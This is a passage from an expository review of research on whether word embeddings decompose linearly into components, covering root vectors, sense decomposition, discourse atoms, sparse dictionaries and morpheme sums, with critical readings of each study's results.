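| Branch of *woman*, orthogonal part | 17 | *actress*, *herself*, *pregnancy*, *spokeswoman* |

The vector for *woman* is longer than the vector for *man* (2.656 compared with 2.311). Hanselowski and Gurevych attribute this to *man* having more uses, which shortens its vector. The branch of *woman* therefore keeps part of what the two words share, like the branch (1, −1) in the numerical example, which is probably why its children include *child* and *husband*. Removing the part that lies along the root leaves a vector at right angles to the root. This vector has fewer children, and they are more clearly female.

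Hanselowski and Gurevych note that this orthogonal part is the exact opposite of the branch of *man*. The method produces this opposition for any two words of unequal length, so it is not a finding about gender. The root lies along the average of the two vectors, and their parts at right angles to that average must cancel. In the numerical example, the orthogonal part of (1, −1) is (0, −1), the opposite of (0, 1). The numbers of children are more informative, since two vectors of equal length in opposite directions have 17 and 4.

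The root is disappointing by comparison, because only *man* and *woman* contain it. If it represented "human being" or "adult", words such as *guy* and *mother* should contain it too. With only two similar words to compare, the root is so long that it stays specific to the pair. The month root came from more words, and its children form a recognizable category.

Hanselowski and Gurevych also used a root to separate two senses of *chair*. They computed the root of *director*, *chairman*, *head*, *executive*, *president* and *speaker* and subtracted it from *chair*. Before the subtraction, the nearest words included *chairperson* and *chairman*. Afterward, the nearest words included *sofa*, *couch*, *recliner* and *stool*, although *chairwoman* remained.

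### Stacking trees into networks

A root and its branches form a small tree, and the root can be an input to another tree. Hanselowski and Gurevych call the resulting structures semantic space networks. In one example, a tree splits *father* and *mother*, another splits *brother* and *sister*, and a third splits the roots of the first two.

Suppose the vectors are (4, 1, 1) for *father*, (4, 1, −1) for *mother*, (4, −1, 1) for *brother* and (4, −1, −1) for *sister*. The roots of the two pairs are (4, 1, 0) for parents and (4, −1, 0) for siblings. The root of these roots is (4, 0, 0), which stands for family relations in general, and its branches are (0, 1, 0) for being a parent and (0, −1, 0) for being a sibling. Every word is now a sum of three parts:

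father = (4, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1)

In the real network, the children of the top root cover many family relations, and the lowest branches mostly reflect gender. For example, *sister* shares a branch with *spokeswoman* and *Miss*. But the category for brothers and sisters also includes *Photo* and *joins*, which a person would not put there.

These sums are exact for any words, even *father*, *Tuesday*, *cheese* and *swim*, because each branch is defined as what remains after subtracting the root. The family network uses seven vectors for four words: the top root, two branches below it and one branch for each word. In the toy example, *mother* and *sister* have the same female branch, (0, 0, −1), but the method does not require this because it computes the two branches from different pairs. To test the linear-composition hypothesis, we would have to check whether the two branches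 agree, which again means comparing offsets.

Networks can still be useful for exploring what a vector contains. One network contrasts *Paris* with *France*, *France* with *Japan*, *Japan* with *Tokyo* and *Tokyo* with *Paris*. Compared with *Japan*, *Tokyo* has a branch that is also contained in the cities *Shanghai*, *Seoul*, *Bangkok* and *Frankfurt*. Compared with *Paris*, it has a branch contained in *Japanese*, *yen* and *Nikkei*, so the attribute found depends on the contrast. This does not always work. The branches of *Paris* are contained only in *Paris*, and no other country contains the root of *France* and *Japan*.

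Another network contrasts *computer* with *mobile* and *mobile* with *camera*, then splits the two roots. *Smartphone*, *handset*, *laptop* and *browser* contain its top root, as do *computer*, *mobile* and *camera*. Two of the four lowest branches have only one child each. They count as meaningful under the definition, but they could just as well be noise specific to one word.

### Completing categories

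Readers can easily interpret lists of children generously, so Hanselowski and Gurevych also ran a scored experiment. In their category completion task, a program gets some members of a category, such as three month names, and must find the others among 50,000 words. They used two collections of categories. The first has 13 mostly closed categories, including weekdays, planets, US states, pronouns and question words, with 374 words in total. The second has 28 categories and 1,146 words from the Google analogy set, including both closed categories such as countries and open ones such as adjectives.

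The competing method was a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the plane that separates examples from counterexamples with the widest margin. Its counterexamples were 100 or 500 words from the rest of the vocabulary. All methods used GloVe vectors, and the scores are averages over five random choices of examples. The F1 score combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1:

| Share of the category given | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
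|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: return only the examples | .182 | .333 | .461 | .571 |
| **Closed categories** | | | | |
| Root | .349 | .494 | .646 | .678 |
| SVM, 100 counterexamples | .443 | .435 | .361 | .311 |
| SVM, 500 counterexamples | .582 | .613 | .585 | .566 |
| **Google categories** | | | | |
| Root | .282 | .406 | .329 | .305 |
| SVM, 100 counterexamples | .357 | .267 | .218 | .201 |
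| SVM, 500 counterexamples | .468 | .474 | .429 | .395 |

The baseline scores above zero because the examples count as part of the answer. If a program receives 40% of a category and returns only those examples, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.4, which gives an F1 of 0.571. A method is useful only if it scores higher than this.

On closed categories, the root always beats the baseline, and at 30% and 40% it also beats the better SVM. With fewer examples, the SVM with 500 counterexamples does clearly better. On the Google categories, the root never beats that SVM, and at 30% and 40% it falls well below the baseline, so the words it adds lower its score overall. If a single category had an F1 of .305 with 40% of its words already given, at least three-quarters of the returned words would be wrong. Both versions of the SVM also fall below the baseline there.

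Some of the words counted as wrong may belong to the category. When the category is a list of a few dozen adjectives, a method loses points for every adjective it finds that isn't on the list. Hanselowski and Gurevych expected open categories to be hard for this reason. The root's score also drops from .406 to .305 as the share of examples grows from 20% to 40%, possibly because a longer list is more likely to include an atypical word, which shortens the root and admits more words from outside the category.

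Hanselowski and Gurevych conclude that their approach outperforms supervised techniques and needs about two orders of magnitude fewer examples than the SVM. The table supports the first claim only for closed categories with at least 30% of the words given. The second claim depends on counting the SVM's 500 counterexamples as data that someone has to supply. They could be drawn at random from the vocabulary without anyone having to choose them, because 500 words out of 50,000 would include only 0.12 month names on average. Going from 100 to 500 counterexamples improved the SVM's results in every column, so adding more might have improved them further.

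Still, it is notable that the root works without counterexamples. When four months are enough to identify the other eight, the information must come from the arrangement of the vectors, because the program was given no examples of non-months. The table omits the simplest alternative, ranking all words by their cosine to the average of the examples. The root points in the same direction as that average, so the comparison would have shown how much the rule for the root's length contributes.

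### Solving analogies with sub-vectors

For the question "*France* is to *Paris* as *Germany* is to what?", Hanselowski and Gurevych build the answer from a "capital" sub-vector and a "German" one. The first is the root of all the capitals in the category. They tried two ways of getting the second:

- The branch method contrasts *Germany* with all the other countries at once and takes its branch.
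- The filter method contrasts *Germany* with one country at a time and takes the root of the resulting branches. The contrast with *France* also reflects what is peculiar to France, and the contrast with *Japan* what is peculiar to Japan. The root should keep only what the branches have in common, which is the German part.

They compared both with the plain, multiplicative and averaged offset rules on the Google set:

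| Method | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Plain offset | .717 | .726 |
| Multiplicative | .725 | .739 |
| Averaged offset | .754 | .740 |
| Branch | .620 | .588 |
| Filter | .797 | .781 |

The filter method beats the plain offset by 8.0 percentage points with GloVe, but it uses all the countries and capitals in the category, while the plain offset uses one pair. The averaged offset is the fairer comparison because it also uses the whole category. The filter method beats it by 4.3 points with GloVe and 4.1 with word2vec.

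The geometry suggests where this gain might come from. If all vectors are equally long, the branch of *Germany* in a contrast with *France* is half of *Germany* − *France*. Averaging such branches over all the other countries gives half of *Germany* minus the average country. The filter method therefore combines two ingredients, the average capital and the difference between *Germany* and the average country, after some shortening. The averaged offset is the sum of nearly the same two ingredients at full strength:

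average capital + (*Germany* − average country)

The filter method may do better because of its different weights rather than a cleaner German component. Testing an averaged offset with adjustable weights would have been a good way to check.

The same reasoning could explain the poor results of the branch method. Hanselowski and Gurevych attribute these to idiosyncrasies in the branches. However, the root of all countries is also shorter than their average, because the least typical country determines its length. Subtracting this root leaves some general "country" meaning in the branch of *Germany*, which pulls the prediction toward the names of countries. Contrasting two country vectors of equal length removes that meaning completely.

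The comparison may also favor the sub-vector methods slightly, because the published algorithm takes the root of the whole list of capitals without first removing the answer. *Berlin* would therefore contribute to the vector used to find *Berlin*. In a list of 50 capitals, *Berlin*'s share is only about 2%, but very small margins often decide analogy questions. The comparison also omits the classifier method of Drozd and colleagues, which uses the same category lists and had already done much better than the averaged offset on other analogy questions.

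Hanselowski and Gurevych call the results significant because the problem is deterministic. Determinism guarantees that running the program again gives the same scores, but it is not evidence that the gain would persist with other words or relations. The usual objections to analogy tests also apply to these scores.

### Why the categories come out wrong

Hanselowski and Gurevych found that the derived categories nearly always miss some of the words that belong in them, and that rare words are the most likely to be missing. With vocabularies larger than 50,000 words, the categories also include more words that don't belong. They suspect that these errors occur because some regions of the vector space are irregular, or because the attributes are present but not linearly separable, meaning that no plane separates the words that have an attribute from those that don't. They believe it is possible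 to find a space in which every attribute is linearly separable.

The method's own rules may cause some of the errors. If rare words have shorter vectors, they can fail the test even when they point in the right direction. A root's plane is also only one of many possible planes, and the SVM found better ones in the same vectors when given 10% or 20% of a category.

In *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020) tested separating planes more widely. For each relation in the BATS collection, they trained an SVM to separate the second words of the pairs, such as capitals, from the first words and their near neighbors. They used the direction perpendicular to this plane as the relation's vector, set its length from the known pairs, and added it to the first word's vector. They then used a classifier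 for the required kind of word to help choose among nearby candidates. They held out the pair being tested and allowed words from the question as answers.

This method had the highest F1 score on all 19 sets of word vectors. For three of them, the scores were:

| Vectors | Averaged offset | Classifier of Drozd and colleagues | Plane with classifier | Plane alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, web pages | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
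| GloVe, Wikipedia and news | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Skip-gram, news | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The last column shows that most of the success does not depend on the classifier. A plane trained with counterexamples gives a better direction than the average of the offsets, and the root method computes something close to that average. The first principal component of the offsets, the direction in which they vary most, did far worse, scoring 0.13 to 0.15 on these three sets without the classifier.

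Kennedy and colleagues also found that the predicted points were further from the correct answers than the start words were, although the predictions had a higher cosine with the answers and a lower one with competing words. The method therefore succeeds by moving away from the wrong words, not by locating the right one. The offsets had mean cosines of only 0.05 to 0.11, but this average covers all kinds of relation, and there are no shuffled pairs to show what to expect by chance. A plane can thus separate capitals from other words even when the step from country to capital differs considerably from pair to pair. For the same reason, a root with the right children is evidence that the words share a direction, but not that they all contain the same amount of it.

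### Later work without dictionaries

No one appears to have published an independent replication of Hanselowski and Gurevych's experiments. Hanselowski's 2020 dissertation, *A Machine-Learning-Based Pipeline Approach to Automated Fact-Checking*, is on a different subject. Guo and colleagues do not mention the method in their review of earlier work on additive composition.

Musil and Marecek (2024) pursued the same aim with a different technique, independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals such as the voices of several people talking at once. It analyzes all the vectors together, so nobody has to choose which words to contrast. Most of the components it found correspond to semantic features, and combining features finds words that have all of them. To check that the components make sense to people, Musil and Marecek used a word intruder test, in which a judge tries to pick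 out the word that doesn't belong with the others.

*Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations* (2025) trains a model to split each word embedding into several smaller embeddings, each with its own semantic content. Polarity was a key factor in how the meanings divided. The study also related the resulting dimensions to brain activity, a check that doesn't depend on word lists.

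## Splitting words into senses

Hanselowski and Gurevych isolated the furniture sense of *chair* by hand-picking six words for its other sense. Doing this for a whole vocabulary requires either a dictionary that lists each word's senses or a method that finds them in the vectors.

### Senses from a dictionary

WordNet, a hand-built database of English, groups words into synsets, which are sets of words with one shared meaning. For example, *lawsuit*, *suit* and *case* form a synset. A lexeme is one word taken in one of its meanings, so *suit* has one lexeme in the lawsuit synset and another in the synset for clothes. Rothe and Schütze (2015), in *AutoExtend*, assume that words and synsets are both sums of lexemes:

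suit = suit (textile) + suit (law)

lawsuit synset = suit (law) + lawsuit (law) + case (law)

Only the word vectors are known at the start. The program finds the rest like this:

1. Give each lexeme a share of its word's vector, with a separate share for each coordinate. (In matrix terms, this multiplies the word vector by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal.) The shares of a word's lexemes add up to 1 in every coordinate.
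2. Add up the lexemes in each synset to get the synset's vector.
3. Divide each synset among its lexemes again, using a second set of shares.
4. Add up each word's lexemes to rebuild the word.
5. Adjust all the shares to reduce the errors, and repeat.

A network that encodes its input and then rebuilds it is called an autoencoder. In this one, the synsets are the code.

Suppose the vector for *suit* is (5, 4), and its textile sense gets 0.8 of the first coordinate and 0.25 of the second. Then *suit* (textile) is (4, 1), and *suit* (law) gets the rest, (1, 3). If *lawsuit* is (1, 4) and *case* is (2, 3), and each has only a legal sense, the lawsuit synset is the sum of these two vectors and *suit* (law), or (4, 10). To reconstruct *suit*, we take 1/4 of that synset's first coordinate and 3/10 of its second, which gives (1, 3). Adding (4, 1) from the clothes synset restores (5, 4).

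Training balances three constraints:

- Synset constraint: the rebuilt words should match the original ones.
- Lexeme constraint: each lexeme should have the same vector on the way to the synset and on the way back.
- Relation constraint: synsets that WordNet links, such as a general term and a more specific one, should have similar vectors. Many synsets contain only one word, so the other constraints provide little information about them.

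The first two constraints cannot determine the split. If we swap the lexemes, so that *suit* (textile) is (1, 3) and *suit* (law) is (4, 1), the lawsuit synset becomes (7, 8). With the right shares, we can still rebuild every word exactly. Almost any other split also works. Only the relation constraint and the initial shares in training favor one split over another.

Although single coordinates mean nothing on their own, diagonal matrices can produce any lexeme vector from a word vector with no zero coordinates, by taking the right share of each coordinate. With 300 coordinates, they also cut the number of values to be learned by a factor of 300. Most of the remaining reduction comes from each word belonging to only a few synsets. Together, the two reduce the total from about 10¹⁵ to about 10⁷.

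Rothe and Schütze started from word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of news. Matching these with WordNet left 54,570 words, 73,844 synsets and 106,167 lexemes. With almost two unknown lexeme vectors for every known word vector, the sums could fit any word vectors. AutoExtend therefore imposes additivity, and its experiments can test only whether the resulting parts are useful.

One experiment was on word-sense disambiguation, which means working out the sense of a word in a given sentence. Rothe and Schütze added synset vectors to an existing system, IMS, that already used parts of speech and neighboring words. As a baseline, they used naive synset vectors, which simply add up the full vectors of the member words. The naive vector for the lawsuit synset therefore includes the clothing sense of *suit*. The accuracies on two standard test sets were:

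| System | Senseval-2 | Senseval-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most frequent sense | 47.6% | 55.2% |
| IMS | 65.2% | 72.3% |
| IMS with naive sums | 62.6% | 69.4% |
| IMS with AutoExtend synsets | 66.5% | 73.6% |

AutoExtend's gain over IMS is small and statistically significant only at the 10% level. AutoExtend beats the naive sums by about 4 points, but it also uses WordNet's relations and they do not, so splitting the words may not account for the whole difference. When the synset vectors were the only features, the best settings gave most of the weight to the relation constraint.

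The second experiment compared the vectors with human ratings of how similar two words are in context. The baseline, plain word vectors, had a correlation of 0.666 with the ratings. Lexeme vectors weighted by how well they fit the context reached 0.698, while synset vectors fell below the baseline, at 0.637.

Averaging a word's lexemes without using the context gave 0.689. This gain is odd, because if the lexemes added up exactly to the word vector, their average would point in the same direction and get the same score. Unless the lexemes were rescaled before averaging, the gain must come from inexact sums. The program allows these because it stops requiring the shares to add up to 1 once the error begins to rise.

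### Weighting senses by frequency

*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, which appeared in its final form in 2018, makes a claim that could turn out to be false:

tie ≈ α₁ tie₁ + α₂ tie₂ + α₃ tie₃

Here tie₁ is the vector that the clothing sense would get if someone labeled every occurrence of *tie* by sense and trained a separate vector for each sense. The other two are the vectors for a drawn match and the act of tying, defined the same way. These definitions don't depend on the sum, so the vectors might not add up to *tie*.

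Arora and colleagues prove that in a version of their random-walk model, each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences. They first show that a word's vector is the average of the vectors of the words around it, passed through a linear transformation that is the same for all words. Suppose *tie* means clothing 300 times and a drawn match 100 times, and the surrounding words' vectors average (4, 0) for clothing and (0, 4) for matches. Over all 400 occurrences they average (3, 1), which is 0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4). A linear transformation preserves weighted sums, so the vector for *tie* is 0.75 times its clothing vector plus 0.25 times its match vector.

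Arora and colleagues tested the intermediate result by estimating the transformation from two-thirds of the words and using it to predict the GloVe vectors of the rest. The predictions were close to the actual vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with about 0.58 without the transformation.

To test the weighted sum itself, they created words with two known senses. They picked pairs of words at random and replaced both words in a pair with one made-up word throughout the corpus, as if every *banana* and every *door* had become *bananadoor*. Then they trained vectors for the made-up words and compared them with the frequency-weighted sums of the original vectors. The average cosines were:

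| Merged pairs | 10 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Arora and colleagues' own vectors | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The last column is an extreme case, since the merged pairs replace about 90% of the vocabulary. Even with ten pairs, the squared error was around 30% of the predicted vector's squared length. Choosing pairs at random is also a problem, because two random words often differ greatly in frequency. If one is twenty times as common as the other, the prediction is almost the same as the common word's vector. A baseline using only that vector would have shown how much the second sense contributes.

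In the first version of the paper, from 2016, Arora and colleagues came closer to answering this because they fitted the weights freely. They merged 100 pairs of words, and the new vectors had an average cosine of 0.97 with the plane containing the two original vectors. The more common word's weight was always about 1, while the rarer word's weight fell only with the logarithm of the frequency ratio.

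The logarithm comes from PMI. If one word is nine times as common as the other, merging them makes the rare word ten times as frequent without adding any occurrences near its typical contexts, so its PMI with them falls by log 10, or 2.3. The common word's PMI falls by only log(10/9), or 0.1. A rare sense with a PMI of 5 in its typical contexts would therefore keep more than half of it, whereas frequency weighting would leave the sense a tenth of its vector. In both versions of the paper, merged words are close to weighted sums, but the weights differ.

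### Real senses

Unlike merged words, which are unrelated by design, the real senses of a word often have something in common. To test real senses, Arora and colleagues computed a vector for each sense from its WordNet definition and example sentences, then measured how close the word's own vector was to the space of all weighted sums of these sense vectors. The average cosine was 0.72 for GloVe and 0.73 for skip-gram, compared with an expected value of about 0.1 for a random vector and three random senses in 300 dimensions. This comparison favors the hypothesis, though, because a definition of one sense is already related to the word and the weights could take any values.

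Wikipedia links provide labels for real occurrences. Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, used them to sort mentions of nouns into 34 classes, so that *apple* is a food when it links to the fruit and an organization when it links to the company. They trained ordinary vectors for the words and separate vectors for each word in each class. Then they trained classifiers to recover all of a word's classes from its ordinary vector, or from a sum of its class vectors. With 300-entry skip-gram vectors, the F1 scores were:

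| Vector | Linear classifier | Non-linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Learned word vector | 0.745 | 0.787 |
| Frequency-weighted sum | 0.699 | 0.752 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.800 | 0.832 |

Random guessing scored 0.273. Rare senses are hard to detect when senses are weighted by frequency, but remain detectable when all senses are weighted equally. The learned vectors fall in between, as we would expect if training gives rare senses more weight than their share of occurrences but less than equal weight. This fits the logarithmic rule of 2016 better than the theorem of 2018, although the classifiers don't measure the weights directly. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that a single vector generally represents frequent senses well and rare ones badly.

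Senses with equal weights can contribute unequally to a word's vector, because sense vectors differ in length. *On the Curious Case of ℓ2 norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022) finds that the squared length of a sense's vector is more strongly related to how often the sense occurs for frequent words than for rare ones. An unweighted sum like AutoExtend's could therefore still favor common senses.

### Discourse atoms

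The vector for *tie* can be split into a weighted sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues narrow the choice by making words share components. They use sparse coding to find about 2,000 vectors, which they call discourse atoms, such that each word vector is approximately a weighted sum of at most five of them. The program repeatedly picks up to five of the current atoms and their weights for each word, then keeps these choices fixed while it adjusts the atoms to fit the word vectors better.

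The vocabulary had about 60,000 words, so a typical atom has to be used for many of them. The clothing part of *tie* must come from an atom also used for *trousers* and *blouse*. The atoms and weights come to about 900,000 numbers, plus a record of which atoms each word uses, compared with 18 million numbers in the word vectors. Unlike AutoExtend's sums, these weighted sums of atoms could fit the word vectors badly.

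These are the words nearest to the five atoms of *tie* and of *spring*:

| *tie* | *spring* |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

Using only the word vectors, with no dictionary or text, the program separated the mechanical sense of *spring* from the season and the stream. But the atoms do not match senses one to one. Two atoms of *tie* are about sport, and the one about opera is a mistake, which is common for the last atom or two. Allowing more than five atoms per word adds components with weights too small to distinguish from noise.

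Most weights are positive, although the method doesn't require it. This makes sense if each use of a word adds something to its vector. In the 2016 version, Arora and colleagues also applied sparse coding to the atoms, representing each with at most two of 200 broader components. The atom for biochemistry was approximately a sum of biology and chemistry.

Arora and colleagues designed a "police lineup" test to compare the program with people. They took 200 words with 704 WordNet senses, and college students described each sense with eight related words. One sense of *bat*, for example, was "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". The program or person is given a word and 20 such descriptions, some of which belong to other words, and has to pick out those that belong to the given word.

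When the program picked four descriptions per word, 65% of its picks were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Random picks would get about 18% and 20%. The program did about as well as graduate students who were not native speakers but had used or studied English for seven to ten years. However, the result does not test the atoms alone, because the program's score combines them with the whole word vector. It includes the word vector because 2,000 atoms are too few to distinguish all the senses in WordNet.

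The atoms can also be roughly compared with AutoExtend, since both were tested on the same collection of word pairs in context. The atoms reached a correlation of 0.652, 0.030 above plain skip-gram vectors, while AutoExtend gained 0.032 over its own word vectors. The starting vectors differed, but these results don't suggest that AutoExtend gained a large advantage from being given the senses.

### Words as sums of other words

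Someone has to look at the words near a discourse atom to decide what it means. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2021) avoids this step by using the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words as the components, so each one already has a label. Another 11 vectors represent grammar. For example, the noun vector is the average of the vectors of all nouns, and the plural vector is the average offset between the words in about 50 singular–plural pairs.

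The method first projects a word onto the grammatical vectors, which are at right angles to each other, and subtracts the result. It then looks for a sum of words that is close to what remains, with a penalty on the total size of the weights that pushes most of them to zero. One of the results is:

heroine ≈ 0.66 hero + 0.35 protagonist + 0.14 actress + 0.13 girl + 0.05 protagonists + 0.01 goddess + grammatical part

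The largest grammatical terms are −0.34 for capitalization and −0.25 for plural, which suits a singular noun in lower case. All the non-grammatical components are whole words, so there is no "female" component. The female part of *heroine* has to come from *actress*, *girl* and *goddess*, each of which brings other meanings. Some equations also contain terms that are hard to explain, such as 0.23 *tractor* and −0.10 *opium* in the equation for *tornado*.

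Templeton tested the components with the word intruder task that Musil and Marecek later used. Each question mixed four words that had high values for a component with one that had a low value, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Components | Intruder found |
|---|---|
| Coordinates of the original FastText vectors | 31% |
| Sparse coding with learned components | 77% |
| Templeton's components | 80% |
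| Templeton's components, with the label shown | 84% |

The first row confirms that people find very little meaning in single coordinates. Learned components and ordinary words differ only within the margin of error, so the main benefit of using words is that they provide labels.

An equation that people can read may still leave out much of the vector. Accuracy on analogy questions was 88% with the original vectors but only 33% with vectors rebuilt from equations of about 20 terms. Getting back to 83% took about 127 terms. Templeton also acknowledges that similar words can get very different equations. This is a serious problem for the linear-composition hypothesis, under which words with the same attribute should share the component for that attribute.

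### Are the components real?

Sparse coding produces components for any set of vectors, even random ones, and people are good at finding themes in lists of words. It would be more convincing if there were only one possible set of components. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that this is the case under three conditions:

- Each vector is an exact sum of at most K components from a dictionary of M, and no weight is negative.
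- No combination of up to 2K components comes close to canceling out.
- Every set of K components occurs together, with a wide enough variety of weights.

No other dictionary can then describe all the vectors exactly with fewer components per vector, and no other dictionary of the same size can do so with the same number. A smaller dictionary needs at least 2K components for some of the vectors.

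Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space at first, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so separate words for *tree* and *sidewalk* would have been better. If the two never appeared apart, separate words would have no advantage, which is why the theorem needs the third condition.

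A vocabulary cannot meet that condition. There are about 265 trillion ways to choose five atoms from 2,000, and 60,000 words can cover hardly any of them. The theorem also requires infinitely many weightings of each combination, which no finite vocabulary can provide. The theorem therefore does not show that the discourse atoms are unique, even if every word vector were an exact sum of five of them.

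The theorem is better suited to models that turn whole texts into vectors, because there is no limit to the number of possible texts. Peng and colleagues tested two such text-embedding models, from Google and Nvidia, but no word vectors, such as word2vec's. Their second theorem predicts that even a dictionary that is too small will recover the most common components, so these should reappear in every larger dictionary. To check this, they trained sparse autoencoders, neural networks that learn sparse sums, on 90 million texts. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 components.

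For the Google model, 72.6% of the 4,096 components in one dictionary had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger dictionaries. For the Nvidia model, 69.4% did. Unrelated directions in spaces with thousands of dimensions almost never match this closely. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their components. For principal components, the share was at most 15% and usually about 1%.

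Some earlier results appear to conflict with these. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learn different components. Others found that a broad component often splits into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues argue that small dictionaries contain blends as well as real components, and that the blends break up in larger dictionaries. In their experiments, a component for the initial letter *a* became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then returned in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries to use more components per text.

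One of the blends in the 4,096-component dictionary responds to the word *transform*, the Transformers films and electrical transformers. The largest dictionary has separate components for all three. Checking whether a component stays the same across dictionary sizes is therefore useful, but two components that nearly always occur together could remain blended at every size. For the discourse atoms, Arora and colleagues checked only that repeated runs with different random starts gave largely the same atoms, and used this to choose the number 2,000. This check can rule out atoms that depend on a particular random start, but it would miss a blend that suits a dictionary of 2,000 atoms, because that blend would appear in every run.

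## Splitting words into stems and endings

We can label a discourse atom only after the program has found it, but we know the components of a word like *weightily* in advance. A morphological lexicon, a database of word structure, divides it into the morphemes, or smallest meaningful parts, *weight*, *-y* and *-ly*. Linguists compile such lexicons without looking at word vectors, so nobody can choose the morphemes to suit the vectors.

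Morphemes also recur across words, as *weight* does in *weightiness* and *-ly* does in thousands of adverbs. We can therefore estimate vectors for *weight*, *-y* and *-ly* from other words, add them and compare the sum with the actual vector of *weightily*. This is the strictest kind of test of the linear-composition hypothesis because the sum can be badly wrong, whereas AutoExtend's sums could fit any word vectors.

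Botha and Blunsom's *Compositional Morphology for Word Representations and Language Modelling* (2014) builds each word's vector by adding the vectors of its morphemes, so training on *abstract* also changes the vectors for *abstraction* and *abstracted*. The morpheme vectors brought similarity scores closer to human ratings in several languages. Because word vectors built this way are sums by design, they can't be used to test whether ordinary word vectors are sums too.

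### Allowing for noise

Cotterell, Schütze and Eisner (2016), in *Morphological Smoothing and Extrapolation of Word Embeddings*, started from finished skip-gram vectors and let them differ from the morpheme sums. In their model, each word has an observed vector v, which skip-gram learned from the corpus, and an underlying vector w, which has to be inferred:

w = sum of the word's morpheme vectors + noise

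v = w + noise that shrinks as the word becomes more frequent

The first kind of noise allows a word to have a meaning of its own. The second reflects that skip-gram learns poor vectors for words it has rarely encountered. Both are Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve. If we simplify by giving both the same basic size in every direction, the most probable vectors are those that minimize

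λ Σ|m|² + Σ|w − morpheme sum|² + Σ n|v − w|²

where m is a morpheme vector, n is how often a word occurs and λ sets the strength of a penalty on long morpheme vectors. The penalty also fixes the zero point because, of all the sets of morpheme vectors with the same sums, it selects the one with the smallest total squared length.

The program alternates between two steps until the vectors stop changing:

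1. Update each morpheme. For every word that contains it, subtract the word's other morphemes from w. Add up the remainders and divide by the number of words plus λ.
2. Update each word. Take a weighted average of v, with weight n, and the morpheme sum, with weight 1.

Suppose three words leave the remainders (2, 1), (3, 0) and (1, 2) for the past tense. With a penalty of λ = 1, the past-tense vector is (6, 3)/4 = (1.5, 0.75), which is shorter than the plain average of (2, 1). With 300 words, the difference would be negligible, so the penalty mainly affects rare morphemes.

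For the second step, suppose a word's morphemes add up to (4, 2) but skip-gram gave it the vector (8, 0). The result depends on how often the word occurs:

| Occurrences | Underlying vector |
|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 2) |
| 1 | (6, 1) |
| 3 | (7, 0.5) |
| 99 | (7.96, 0.02) |

A word that never occurs has no observed vector, so its underlying vector is the sum of its morpheme vectors. This is the "extrapolation" in the paper's title. The "smoothing" applies to rare words, whose vectors move toward the sum, while the vectors of common words stay nearly unchanged.

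Bhatia, Guthrie and Eisenstein (2016) developed a similar model the same year. It also treats a word's vector as unknown, starts with an estimate based on the word's morphemes, and revises that estimate using evidence from text.

### Five languages

Extrapolation matters most for languages in which each word has many forms. Cotterell and colleagues used these lexicons, together with text from Wikipedia:

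| Language | Lexicon | Forms in the lexicon | Words of text | Forms that never occur in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | MorfFlex | 25,226,946 | 83 million | 97.9% |
| English | CELEX | 79,208 | 1,779 million | 2.3% |
| German | CELEX | 365,530 | 609 million | 43.9% |
| Spanish | Wiktionary | 668,681 | 396 million | 66.1% |
| Turkish | Wiktionary | 118,786 | 59 million | 32.2% |

Skip-gram alone would provide no vector for almost 25 million Czech forms. Hlaváčová, Mikulová and colleagues report in *MorfFlex* that the Czech lexicon has since grown to more than 100 million forms of over a million words. The lexicon lists each form with its dictionary form and a grammatical tag. An English lexicon of this kind would list *went* as *go* plus past tense, so the grammatical attribute does not depend on spelling.

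Cotterell and colleagues found that the smoothed vectors did better than the original ones on analogies, word similarity and predicting neighboring words, across several languages and corpus sizes. This supports using morpheme sums when data are scarce, but it is a lenient test of the hypothesis. Skip-gram learns nothing about a word that never occurs in its training data, so even a rough sum should do better than its vector for that word.

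Breaking the prediction scores down by word frequency can also mislead. As the corpus grows, fewer words remain unseen, and those that do are more unusual. Cotterell and colleagues point out that the scores for unseen, rare and common words can therefore all get worse while the overall score improves.

### Derived words

Inflection produces different forms of the same word, such as *runs* and *ran*. Derivation produces new words, such as *questionable* from *question*, and often changes the meaning in less regular ways. In *Joint Semantic Synthesis and Morphological Analysis of the Derived Word*, Cotterell and Schütze (2017) tested whether the parts of a derived word predict its vector. They used 10,000 English words from CELEX and 10,000 German words from DErivBase, a lexicon of German derivation, and tested on words held out from training.

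Each stem was represented by its ordinary word vector, such as the vector of *question*, and new vectors were learned only for prefixes and suffixes. For words with a single suffix, the best-fitting suffix vector is close to the average offset between the derived words and their stems. The additive version is therefore closely related to the averaged offset rule for analogies, but it is scored by the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors, so a prediction gets no credit just because the correct word happens to be its nearest neighbor.

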